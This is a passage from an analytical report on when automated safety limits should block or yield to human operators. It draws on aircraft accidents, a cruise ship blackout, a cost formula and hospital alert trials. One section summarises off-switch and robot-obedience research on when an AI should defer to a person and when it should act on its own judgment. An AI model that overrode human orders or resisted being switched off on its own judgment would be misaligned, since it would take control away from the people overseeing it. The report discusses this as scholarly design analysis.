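CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), the report of Spain's accident investigators, explains how. With landing flaps fully extended, the protection was supposed to engage at an angle of attack of 12° and hold the aircraft below 15°. The software did not wait for the measured angle to reach 12°, however. It made a prediction:

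predicted angle = measured angle + f × rate of increase

The rate is in degrees per second, and f rose from 0 to 1 as the pilots' backward stick input went from 5° to 10°. With the stick 10° back, an angle of 8° rising at 5° per second counted as 13°. The designers added this term so that the protection would engage earlier if a pilot manoeuvred very aggressively.

Below 100 feet, a downdraught suddenly reduced the aircraft's angle of attack by 5°, and an updraught then raised it again. Both pilots were pulling back on their sidesticks to slow the descent. An Airbus adds the two sidestick inputs together. Because their sum exceeded 10°, the software gave full weight to how fast the angle of attack was increasing and engaged the protection, although the measured angle of attack never exceeded 10°. CIAIAC thought the protection would probably not have engaged if only one pilot had been pulling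 back.

Once the protection was active, the software reduced the angle of attack that the stick commanded if the aircraft was losing speed. This was meant to damp a slow oscillation in which an aircraft alternately climbs while slowing down and descends while speeding up. At Bilbao, a tailwind gust reduced the airspeed, and CIAIAC says the computers could have treated this as part of such an oscillation. The pilots needed to raise the nose, but they would have had to push the stick forward to release the protection. The aircraft hit the runway descending at 1,200 feet per minute with its nose slightly down. The nose gear collapsed, and the airframe was not worth repairing. One passenger was seriously injured, probably in the evacuation.

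The designers were right about the angle at which the wing would stall, and the sensors measured the actual angle correctly. The prediction was wrong because it treated a gust as the beginning of a stall. The pilots could not have checked that calculation, but they knew that the runway was seconds away and that the aircraft was sinking too fast, as two automatic warnings also indicated. They were therefore better placed to judge the danger of obeying the limit, and the system was fairly clearly wrong to block their command. A soft limit that gave way to a harder pull might have let them raise the nose in time. A separate switch would probably have been too slow, because the aircraft descended the last 100 feet in about five seconds.

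Airbus later removed the prediction term from the A320's software. It also changed the protection so that, below 200 feet, it would release without the pilots pushing forward, provided they were not pulling hard and the measured angle was more than 2° below the threshold. FlightGlobal reported that this was the second time Airbus had modified this protection. An aircraft below 200 feet is usually landing or taking off, so designers can use its height, which the A320 already measured, as a rough indication of what the pilot is trying to do. Designers can therefore account for some of the context that seems available only to the operator.

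Other purposes are harder for designers to anticipate. In January 2009 an A320 lost nearly all thrust after hitting birds over New York, and its crew ditched in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. In the last seconds the captain held the stick fully back to soften the impact, but the protection kept the angle of attack below its normal maximum, partly through the same kind of damping. The software had no special provision for a pilot who wanted to hit the water as gently as possible. The protection was still valuable, because it let the captain pull fully back without stalling while flying slowly with almost no thrust. The ditching is weaker evidence than Bilbao that the protection can wrongly block a pilot, because it is uncertain how much a slightly higher angle would have softened the impact.

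### Qantas 72 and a limit applied to false data

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its computers twice pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. The designers had set the safety limit correctly, but the computers had an incorrect estimate of how close the aircraft was to it.

According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the aircraft had three units that supplied air data. The flight computers normally used the average of the angles of attack from units 1 and 2. If either angle differed greatly from the other two readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This method could handle a single false spike, but not spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Unit 1 was now producing many spikes, and the computers accepted the false data and lowered the nose to 8.4° below the horizon.

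The captain pulled back immediately, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. It descended 690 feet before he returned it to its assigned height. In the sudden movement, almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew.

The captain had good evidence that some of the data was wrong. For two minutes before the first upset, his airspeed and altitude displays had fluctuated, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments had not. The crew had received brief warnings of both a stall and excessive speed, which are opposite problems. The weather was clear and there had been no turbulence. The captain was already flying by the other instruments, and he had better information than the computers about whether the aircraft was about to stall.

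But he had no reason to expect the computers to act on the false data, because none of the messages before the upset indicated a problem with the flight controls. An override would have been most useful during those two minutes, before anything seemed to require one. Once the nose had dropped, the computers responded to the stick again before a pilot could have found and used a switch. They pushed the nose down again less than three minutes later, so switching off the faulty source between the two upsets could have prevented the second.

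The ATSB lists the peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations that the designers used to look for such errors while developing the flight controls in 1991 and 1992. None revealed the weakness in how the computers handled false readings. The Qantas flight was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this weakness led to a pitch-down command. Airbus later redesigned how the computers processed the readings. The pilots could recognise false readings that the designers had not prepared for, but only the designers could have changed the computers' response to them.

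### How the Lufthansa crew regained control

The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 had much more time, but no emergency procedure for frozen angle-of-attack sensors. Their A321 left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board, and the flight led EASA to order such a procedure that December. Germany's air accident investigators describe the flight in an interim report (BFU, 2015).

About eight minutes after take-off, two of the three sensors froze at readings that the aircraft processed as an angle of attack of about 4.5°. As the Mach number rose, the protection threshold fell, reaching 4.2° near 31,000 feet. The captain noticed that the warning band on his speed display was growing unusually quickly. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate, which would be sensible if the aircraft were really approaching a stall. He then disconnected the autopilot, and the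 protection immediately lowered the nose.

With the stick released, the computers tried to reduce the angle of attack to 4.2°. The frozen sensors could not register any reduction, so the nose continued to drop. Pulling the stick back raised the target, to a maximum of 5.8° at that Mach number. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was still descending at about 4,000 feet per minute when he told the captain that the aircraft was not responding properly. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet.

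The captain could stop the descent because the maximum permitted angle of attack was above the frozen reading. That maximum falls as the Mach number rises, so at a higher speed even full back stick might not have been enough. The crew still had to keep the stick more than halfway back for most of the next hour.

The crew could establish that the aircraft was not near a stall. Their handbook listed the speeds to expect for given combinations of engine power and nose attitude, and they used it to confirm that their airspeed reading was correct. But they could not tell why the protection had engaged. The handbook had no procedure for the situation, and resetting two of the flight computers one after the other did not help.

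Technicians on the ground worked out the cause from the three angle-of-attack values, which the aircraft had sent them in an automatic message. They first suggested that the crew call up the values in the cockpit and, if necessary, switch off air data unit 3. The crew switched it off, but nothing changed. Unit 3 was connected to the only working sensor, and the computers had already rejected that sensor's values because they disagreed with those from the two frozen ones. The technicians then wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen and suggested switching off their units, or perhaps only unit 2. At 8.59, about 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off unit 2. The flight controls left normal law, the protection stopped, and the captain no longer had to pull back. The autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

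The crew could tell that the limit was wrong long before anyone knew how to remove it. Pulling on the stick only partly counteracted the protection, but it gave them time to find out. The technicians, who were neither operators nor designers, contributed by comparing three numbers. The crew might have done the same much sooner if the cockpit had displayed those numbers prominently.

The designers also had difficulty finding a permanent remedy. An examination of the three sensors at their manufacturer, which BFU attended, found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. EASA and the US Department of Transportation later issued directives requiring airlines to replace certain types of sensor. EASA had earlier proposed cone-shaped cover plates to keep ice away from the base of the sensors, but withdrew the proposal because it suspected that such plates had contributed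 to a blockage of all the sensors on an A330.

### The engine shutdowns on the Viking Sky

The operator should have a stronger case for overriding a limit that protects only equipment, because people matter more than an engine. The cruise ship Viking Sky appears to be an example. On 23 March 2019 it was carrying 1,374 people through a storm in Hustadvika, a dangerous stretch of the Norwegian coast, when its three working diesel generators shut down automatically because of low oil pressure. The ship lost propulsion and steering and drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground.

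The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024) attributes the accident to low oil levels in the generators' tanks combined with the ship's motion, which exposed the suction pipes to air, and not to the shutdowns. The protection systems had correctly detected a loss of oil pressure. An engine that runs without enough oil may soon destroy itself, and the ship needed those engines to get away from the rocks. Because they had stopped in time, the crew could restart them after adding oil, so the limit that protected the equipment probably also protected the people on board.

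An override would have been hard to use well. About 1,000 alarms registered in the first ten seconds of the blackout, and the engineers did not immediately understand why the engines had stopped. They began adding oil about 14 minutes later. Keeping the engines running might have been right if a few more minutes of power would have taken the ship to safety, but the engineers could hardly have estimated whether the engines would last that long without oil.

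The control system slowed the recovery. Before starting an engine locally, the engineers had to reset its shutdown alarm there, and they also had to reset the alarm in the control room. Some attempts to restart and reconnect the engines failed because the engineers took the steps in the wrong order. It took 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors working. A designer could have made the restart simpler without weakening the limit on oil pressure.

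After the power returned, protecting equipment conflicted more clearly with protecting people. When the propellers rose out of the water in the heavy seas, the propulsion motors could speed up and trigger their overspeed protection. The captain asked the chief engineer to control the motors by hand to prevent this, and an electrician stood by to reset the protection quickly whenever it tripped. They left the limit in force but shortened each interruption, which was a reasonable compromise for a ship that had to avoid drifting.

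The accident also shows that the designer may not have found a boundary even when best placed to find it. Nobody had calculated how much rolling and pitching the oil tanks could tolerate, according to NSIA, and the crew had no instructions on the correct oil level. When engineers on a sister ship asked the engine manufacturer, it could not give a clear answer because the shipyard had designed the tanks. NSIA concluded that the tanks did not meet international safety rules. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* disputes that conclusion but agrees that the ship sailed with too little oil.

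Low-level alarms had sounded during the voyage, but the remote gauges that triggered them were inaccurate, and the engineers had gradually stopped trusting the gauges. They measured the tanks by hand that morning and considered the levels normal. An inaccurate instrument can do harm even when operators know it is inaccurate, because they may disregard a correct warning.

### When everyone relies on the same faulty instrument

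The crew of the A320 that stalled near Perpignan in 2008 did not know that two of its angle-of-attack sensors had frozen. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze at altitude. The crew then slowed the aircraft to check that its automated protection would engage, at what the Flight Safety Foundation calls a relatively low altitude. The protection did not engage, and all seven people on board died.

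The pilots were counting on the limit to stop them, but the computers did not apply it because the frozen sensors showed a safe angle. The crew believed that the protection was about to work and the computers were using the false angle, so their judgements did not conflict, and the aircraft could have stalled under either an operator-first or a designer-first rule.

An independent measurement might have saved the crew. They could have used the aircraft's weight to calculate the speed at which the protection should engage, and abandoned the test if the aircraft went below it. This check would have relied on the airspeed sensors instead of the frozen ones. The operators at Three Mile Island could similarly have used the falling pressure to correct their reading of the pressurizer. Without an independent measurement, neither the operator nor the protection system can judge better than the other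 how close the machine is to its limit, and the designer can help only by providing such a measurement.

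## Calculating which rule causes less harm

When the operator and the protection system have different evidence, either can be wrong while the other is right. Whether a limit should be hard or soft then depends on how often each is wrong and how much harm those errors cause. Inagaki and Sheridan worked out part of this calculation for a driver changing lanes. Their equations give the chance that a warning, a soft limit or a hard limit will prevent an accident, but do not quantify the harm caused when a limit stops a safe lane change.

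### The lane-change model

The car's computer makes two judgements. It first works out whether the driver intends to change lanes, for example from how often the driver glances at the side mirror. If so, it checks whether a faster car is coming up behind in the other lane. Either judgement can be wrong, so the model needs separate symbols for what is true and what the computer concludes:

- A means that the driver is about to change lanes, and "A", in quotation marks, means that the computer has concluded this.
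- U means that the lane change is unsafe, and S that it is safe. "U" means that the computer has concluded that it is unsafe.
- BO means that the driver breaks off the lane change.
- P(x|y) is the probability of x when y is true.

If the driver is about to make an unsafe lane change, the probability of preventing an accident is

Warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

Soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

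Hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Here soft protection stiffens the steering wheel, and hard protection ignores the steering for a while.

The first two factors are the same in all three lines. Suppose the computer detects 95% of intended lane changes and correctly identifies 95% of the unsafe ones. Hard protection then prevents about 90% of the accidents. If 60% of drivers give way to a warning and 80% to a stiffer wheel, the warning prevents 54% and the stiffer wheel 72%. Hard protection always does at least as well as the other two, because their figures are its figure multiplied by a probability that cannot exceed 1. Better sensors would raise all three figures, but hard protection would still do at least as well as the others.

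The computer can also object to a safe lane change, with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S) in all three systems. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the consequences of this mistake differ, so hard protection may prevent more accidents but do more harm when the computer is wrong. A wrong warning annoys the driver, and the driver can push through a wrongly stiffened wheel, but hard protection prevents the lane change. The driver may only miss an exit, or may be left heading for an obstacle.

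The equal probabilities also assume that all three systems act at the same moment. A computer that waits for more evidence should make fewer mistakes, but a late warning leaves the driver little time to react. Hard protection needs no reaction from the driver, so designers could let it wait longer, which might make it act wrongly less often than a warning system. Designers might still make it act early because, according to Inagaki and Sheridan, engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed hazards.

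### Adding the costs of both errors

The following extension of the model is this report's own and not Inagaki and Sheridan's. It compares a hard limit with a soft one, starting from the moment the system objects to a demand. It needs five quantities:

- q is the chance that a demand the system objects to is really unsafe.
- r is the chance that the operator persists against a soft limit when right, meaning that the demand is safe.
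- w is the chance that the operator persists when wrong.
- B is the cost of a wrong block.
- C is the cost of a wrong crossing.

A hard limit blocks every demand that would cross it, safe or unsafe. Its only harm comes from blocking the safe ones, so its average harm per blocked demand is (1 − q)B, where q is the share of blocked demands that are unsafe and B is the average harm of blocking a safe one.

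With a soft limit, the operator abandons a safe demand with probability 1 − r, which counts as a wrong block, and overrides the limit to make an unsafe demand with probability w. The average harm is (1 − q)(1 − r)B + qwC.

The hard limit does less harm when its cost is the smaller of the two. Removing the terms that appear on both sides leaves (1 − q)rB < qwC, or

q/(1 − q) > (r/w) × (B/C)

The left side is the odds that an objection is correct, and the right side is the threshold those odds must exceed. The threshold rises when the operator is better at telling good objections from bad ones, and when a wrong block does more harm relative to a wrong crossing.

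Dividing both sides of the formula by r/w turns the left side into the odds that a demand is unsafe, given that the operator has seen the objection and insisted anyway. If the two errors are equally harmful, a hard limit is justified only when an operator who insists is still more likely to be wrong than right, which is a stricter test than whether the system is usually right.

If r and w are equal, the operator's persistence is no evidence of whether the demand is safe, and the choice between the rules depends only on the system's accuracy and how much harm each kind of error causes. If operators never persist when wrong, the soft limit always does less harm. Making a soft limit stiffer may discourage operators who are right as well as those who are wrong, so it raises the threshold only if it reduces w by a larger proportion than r.

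*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected losses to decide whether a person or a machine is better at detecting a failure. The calculation requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the losses and benefits from each outcome, and how common failures are. A soft limit adds a step to this calculation, because the operator decides after the system signals that an action exceeds the limit.

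### A worked example

Suppose operators make 1,000 demands, of which 200 are unsafe. The system flags 99% of the unsafe demands and 5% of the safe ones. It therefore flags 198 unsafe demands and 40 safe ones, so the odds that a flagged demand is unsafe are 198/40 = 4.95. Operators persist with 90% of the flagged demands that are safe and 30% of those that are unsafe. If blocking a safe demand does as much harm as allowing an unsafe one, a hard limit causes less harm than letting operators override whenever the odds exceed 0.9/0.3 = 3, as they do here.

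The table compares this case with two others. It counts a wrong crossing as one unit of harm and leaves out the two unsafe demands that the system misses, because they cause the same harm under either limit.

| Case | Odds that an objection is correct | Threshold | Harm with hard limit | Harm with soft limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false objections, B = C | 4.95 | 3 | 40 | 63.4 |
| 10% false objections, B = C | 2.5 | 3 | 80 | 67.4 |
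| 5% false objections, B = 2C | 4.95 | 6 | 80 | 67.4 |

In the first case, the soft limit causes 63.4 units of harm, 4 from wrong blocks and 59.4 from wrong crossings. Doubling either the rate of false objections or the harm done by each wrong block reverses the result. Both changes produce the same totals because each doubles the harm from wrong blocks.

With no limit and no warning, all 200 unsafe demands would go through. In the first case, the soft limit prevents about two-thirds of the resulting harm, so most of the benefit comes from warning the operator. Making the limit hard prevents a further 23 units of harm.

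The example's 20% share of unsafe demands favours the hard limit. If only one lane change in 1,000 were unsafe, the same sensors would produce about 50 false alarms for every correct one. With the same r and w, the hard limit would then do less harm only if a wrong crossing were at least 150 times as harmful as a wrong block. A collision may well be that much worse than a missed exit, but a driver whom the car wrongly stopped 50 times for each accident it prevented would probably look for a way to turn the system off.

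The formula also helps explain why stalling and overstressing call for different treatment. When a stall limit works from correct measurements, q is close to 1, and a soft limit would do better only if the pilot were extraordinarily good at recognising the exceptions. When a pilot demands more than 2.5 g at the bottom of a steep dive, q is lower and the threshold is higher, because a wrong block could kill everyone on board. At Bilbao, the relevant q was the chance that the software's predictions were right, which is lower than the chance that a real stall would be harmful.

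### When the errors are not independent

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's two judgements fail independently. If a single fault caused both to fail together, hard protection would prevent more accidents than the equations predict, because fewer cases would involve a failure. If each judgement fails 5% of the time, at least one fails in nearly 10% of cases when the failures are independent, but in only 5% when they always coincide. Hard protection still prevents the most accidents in either case.

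Links between the system's errors and the operator's matter more. A safe lane change that the computer mistakes for an unsafe one probably looks dangerous to the driver too, who may then give way. If r fell from 0.9 to 0.5 for this reason, the threshold would drop to about 1.7, and the hard limit would cause less harm even with 10% false objections. The opposite can also happen, as when the captain of the Qantas A330 had good evidence that the computers were wrong. A designer therefore needs to measure r and w in cases where the system has objected, because a general test of the operator's skill could give the wrong values.

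If the operator and the system both miss the same hazard, as happened near Perpignan, the system does not intervene. The accident then counts equally against hard and soft limits, so it does not affect the comparison.

### When the operator's judgement depends on time

The formula treats r and w as fixed, but an operator with ten seconds to think may judge much better than one with two. Inagaki built a probability model of one such case, an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should normally stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and continue into the air if it has reached V1. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and begin braking if so. The alert may also be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure.

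The model compares the expected loss from leaving the decision to the pilot with the loss from automating it. Neither arrangement is best throughout the take-off run. *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter by the same author, explains that the pilot should make the decision if the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should make it if the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

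A different cockpit display could let the pilot keep the decision throughout. An "engine failure" message means the pilot should stop before V1 but continue after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. A "go" or "abort" message would remove that step. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, which the chapter summarises, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between the person and the computer.

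### Costs that nobody has agreed on

The formula depends only on the ratio of B to C, so designers don't have to put a price on an accident. In the first case of the table, the hard limit causes less harm unless a wrong block is more than 1.65 times as harmful as a wrong crossing. Judging whether the ratio is above 1.65 is easier than estimating it exactly.

However, using a single average harm for all wrong blocks can be misleading. Operators may push hardest when a wrong block would do the most harm, for example when a driver is about to hit something. A soft limit would then prevent more harm than r and B suggest, because the remaining wrong blocks would be mostly harmless. The formula also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it, so a limit that saved drivers some inconvenience at a small risk to pedestrians would be acceptable if the total were lower.

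People may also disagree about what to count. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. According to Inagaki's chapter, the operators and automation were expected to finish fastest if the computer gave the operator a limited time to veto each action, but the operator's mental workload was lowest if the computer acted first and reported afterwards. The simulation could not determine whether speed or workload mattered more.

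### Rare events and missing data

The hardest quantities to estimate are r and w, because they describe what people do in situations that rarely occur. Sheridan, quoted in Inagaki's chapter, made a similar complaint about an older method of dividing work by listing what people and machines each do better. He said the method requires context-dependent data that are "mostly unavailable".

A small number of cases is not enough to choose between the limits. Suppose researchers found 20 incidents in which a soft limit had activated correctly, and the operator had persisted in six of them. They would estimate w at 0.3, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.5. With r at 0.9, the threshold could then be anywhere from 1.8 to 6. The example's odds of 4.95 and 2.5 both fall in that range, so the designer could not tell from the data which limit to choose in either case.

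Simulators can supply more cases, but only of situations someone has thought of. A designer who used the A330's development tests to estimate the rate of false interventions would have missed the weakness that later affected the Qantas flight.

Rogers' argument about unforeseen situations is a reason to think that q is lower than the designers' tests suggest. It should change the decision when the odds are only slightly above the threshold. In the first case of the table, for example, the result reverses if false objections rise from 5% to a little over 8%. The argument has much less force when the odds are hundreds of times the threshold. The formula is therefore more useful for finding how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision than for producing an exact answer.

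### Operators who adapt to the limit

All the quantities so far could change once people get used to the limit. Operators may bypass a hard limit that blocks them too often. A clinician, for example, may turn off an infusion pump's dose-checking software. While the limit is off, every unsafe demand goes through. In the table's first case, a hard limit would do more harm than a soft one if operators switched it off for more than about 15% of their demands and left the soft one on.

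A high rate of false objections favours a soft limit at first but may later make it useless, because operators may begin to confirm every demand without thinking, so that both r and w approach 1. In the table's second case, the soft limit did better, with 67.4 units of harm against 80, but its harm would rise to 198 if operators persisted every time.

Operators may also take less care because they expect the limit to protect them. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, reports that regulators in Japan feared drivers would stop watching the road, so emergency braking systems at that time braked to reduce the damage from a collision instead of trying to avoid it.

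Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on an emergency brake in this way. The brake acts for only a few seconds, which is too short for the driver to do anything useful with the attention saved. A driver who saw it fail could not step in either. Cruise control that keeps a safe distance is different, because drivers use it every day and can relax while it works. This reasoning is plausible for a brake that drivers rarely see working, but operators may also rely on a limit because someone tells them to, as Airbus does in its terrain procedure.

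If operators do become less careful, the formula can give a misleading answer. Suppose that after the designers fit a hard limit, the number of unsafe demands doubles from 200 to 400 per 1,000. There would be 396 correct objections and 30 false ones, so the odds that an objection was correct would rise from 4.95 to 13.2. The hard limit would look better justified, even though it had caused the extra unsafe demands. The number of unsafe demands it missed would also have doubled. To avoid this mistake, a designer has to compare the total harm under each limit, using the operator behaviour that each one produces.

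### When should a machine defer to a person?

AI researchers have studied a related question in which a machine proposes an action and a person can stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to benefit a person but is uncertain how much the person would value a particular action. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person's decision. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, while waiting for a person who never errs is worth 6. If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait if the person errs less than 40% of the time. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the person might err. The paper gives the example of a self-driving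 car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. That is doubtful in an emergency, given how the crews at Warsaw and on China Airlines flight 006 misread their situations when lives were at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original paper's assumptions about error and uncertainty typically unrealistic, and extends the result to any pattern of error or uncertainty.

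*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that is uncertain what a person wants and learns it from a series of orders. The paper also assumes that the person knows what is valuable but sometimes gives a poor order, with more harmful mistakes being less likely. If the person is imperfect and the robot's model is right, the robot can do better than it would by obeying every order. In simulations, however, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about could do worse than one that simply obeyed, while a robot whose model included irrelevant extra features still did better. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers should err on the side of obedience. A load-factor limiter on an aircraft near a hill has this kind of incomplete model, because it leaves out the terrain. But their argument is weaker when the operator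 is wrong about the facts, such as when a pilot firmly believes that working instruments have failed, because their model treats the person's errors as random slips in pursuing a correct goal.

Both papers give the person knowledge that the machine lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information, which is closer to the position of a pilot and a flight computer. If one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely decide alone. Otherwise, the best arrangement may divide the decisions between them. In one example, an AI assistant has code for either the old or the new version of a person's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the person knows which version is installed. Running old code on the new system does little harm, but running new code on the old system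 crashes the computer. The assistant does best if it runs old code immediately and asks about new code. This policy is worth 1.75 on average, compared with 1 for always asking.

Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty and that the person responds rationally. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds one penalty for asking and another for human oversight. On an aircraft, the main drawback of asking is that it takes time, which the crew at Bilbao did not have.

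## What people do when a limit blocks, resists or warns them

Hospitals are a good place to study how often operators persist against a limit, rightly or wrongly, because their prescribing software and infusion pumps record each alert and what the clinician did next. Researchers can also randomly assign clinicians to different kinds of limit, which would be hard to do with airline pilots.

### A block that a phone call could lift

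Patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists telephoned clinicians who prescribed both, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested a stronger measure there and at a second Philadelphia hospital.

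According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a trade article based partly on an interview with Strom, the researchers randomised 1,981 clinicians and analysed 1,971, nearly all of them doctors in training. In one group, the computer refused orders that would put a patient on both drugs. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, quote the on-screen message, which described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the block by telephoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems. The control group had no block, and pharmacists kept telephoning them as before.

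The alert was a soft limit with a laborious override, although the researchers called it a "nearly hard stop". A clinician who made the call could still prescribe both drugs.

Strom and Schinnar counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not order the same drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of the 194 alerts in the blocked group, or 57.2%. In the control group, clinicians placed 148 orders that would have set off the alert and dropped 20 of them, or 13.5%. Strom and Schinnar write that the blocked clinicians were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure matches the drop in the odds of reordering, not in the probability. The block roughly halved the reordering rate, from 86% to 43%.

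The ten-minute measure may exaggerate the difference between the groups. A blocked clinician who telephoned the pharmacy an hour later would count as a success, while a control clinician who changed the prescription after a pharmacist's call an hour later would not. But the measure may also miss some successes. In 78 of the 83 cases where a blocked clinician reordered, the drug was warfarin. The message told those clinicians that the computer would process the warfarin once they stopped the antibiotic. Read literally, the measure counts it as a failure if a clinician did stop the antibiotic and then reordered the warfarin, even though the patient would be taking only one of the drugs. The trial therefore shows clearly that the block changed what clinicians ordered, but shows less clearly how many patients ended up taking both drugs.

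The 194 alerts involved only 55 clinicians and 52 patients, and the 148 control orders involved only 45 clinicians and 44 patients.

### Four delayed treatments

The hospitals' ethics board was at first so sure the block would work that it questioned whether a control group was ethical. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check monthly for unintended effects. They found four in the blocked group. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The board stopped the trial in February 2007, about a month before its planned end.

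Accounts differ on whether the block harmed these patients. A press release from Penn Medicine, the university's health system, states that none of the four came to harm. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom telling the Wall Street Journal that the block "actually hurt people". The paper, in the passage that Fierce Healthcare reproduces, describes "clinically important treatment delays" and does not mention an injury. The researchers reviewed the four patients' records and found no infection or clotting problem that the delays could have caused. The block seems to have put the four patients at risk by delaying drugs they needed, but nobody found a resulting injury.

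The trial did not measure how much bleeding the block prevented, and Strom and Schinnar accept that its benefits may or may not have outweighed the delays. By a rough calculation, the blocked clinicians dropped about 85 more orders than they would have at the control group's rate, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. If all 85 orders were mistakes, the block did more good than harm unless a typical delay was more than 21 times as harmful as a typical joint prescription. Counting patients instead of alerts lowers the ratio to about six, because the same patients set off several alerts each. The ratio would be lower still if some of the dropped orders were justified.

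The ethics board could link the delays to particular patients and dates, but it had no way to see bleeding that did not occur. After the trial, the hospitals went back to telephone calls from pharmacists. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

### An alert that needed only a response

The same group tested a much weaker obstacle in another trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010). Common anti-inflammatory painkillers also make bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin, and 1,963 clinicians saw one of two alerts when they ordered both drugs. The control group saw the software's ordinary passive alert, and the others saw a customised one that they had to answer before continuing. The trial began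 a week before the antibiotic trial and ran until December 2007.

Requiring an answer made no detectable difference. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 114 of 464 customised alerts (25%), which required an answer, compared with 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert as with the passive one (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The customised alert could have helped or hurt somewhat, but the interval excludes an effect close to that of the block.

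The two trials differed in several ways, so they do not show how much of the difference in results was due to effort, the most obvious explanation. Clicking takes so little effort that it discourages hardly anyone, while telephoning a pharmacist interrupts the clinician's work. But the trials also involved different drugs. Strom described the antibiotic interaction as one of the very few "that have been shown to matter", so clinicians may have taken it more seriously. The block's wording was also much stronger, and a clinician who telephoned had to justify the order to a pharmacist, who might know something the clinician did not.

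Requiring effort filters overrides well only if operators who are right are more willing to make that effort than operators who are wrong. Neither trial measured this. A mistaken doctor may be confident enough to telephone at once, and a doctor who is right may delay the call because they are busy. The four delays are evidence that the block held up some justified treatment as well as unjustified treatment. In the threshold formula's terms, the phone call probably lowered persistence among both kinds of clinician, but we cannot tell from the trial which group's persistence fell more.

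The exemption for Pneumocystis pneumonia worked differently, because clinicians had to enter a fact about the patient to use it. They could have abused it by entering a false reason, but they used it for only seven alerts. It may have been too little known. The message that Strom and Schinnar quote mentions telephoning the pharmacy but not this exemption, and one of the four affected patients missed preventive treatment with that same antibiotic.

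### What infusion pumps record

Data from infusion pumps cover far more decisions than the Philadelphia trials but lack random assignment. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, which staff of the pump manufacturer Baxter published in September 2026, covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. The pumps averaged about one alert for every three infusions that used the dose-checking software.

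Clinicians overrode 92.9% of the alerts for soft dose limits and 97.8% of the soft alerts for changing the infusion rate by more than a set percentage in one step. Many of the rate-change alerts were probably unnecessary, because nurses often make large changes on purpose when adjusting a dose to the patient's response.

Baxter's staff could not tell how many overrides were appropriate, because the records held no information about the patients. The 93% override rate may mean that clinicians ignore correct warnings or that the pumps give few of them. If 10 of every 100 soft-limit alerts were correct, clinicians must have overridden at least 3 correct ones, because they withdrew the dose after only about 7 of the 100. If only 5 were correct, clinicians could have heeded them all.

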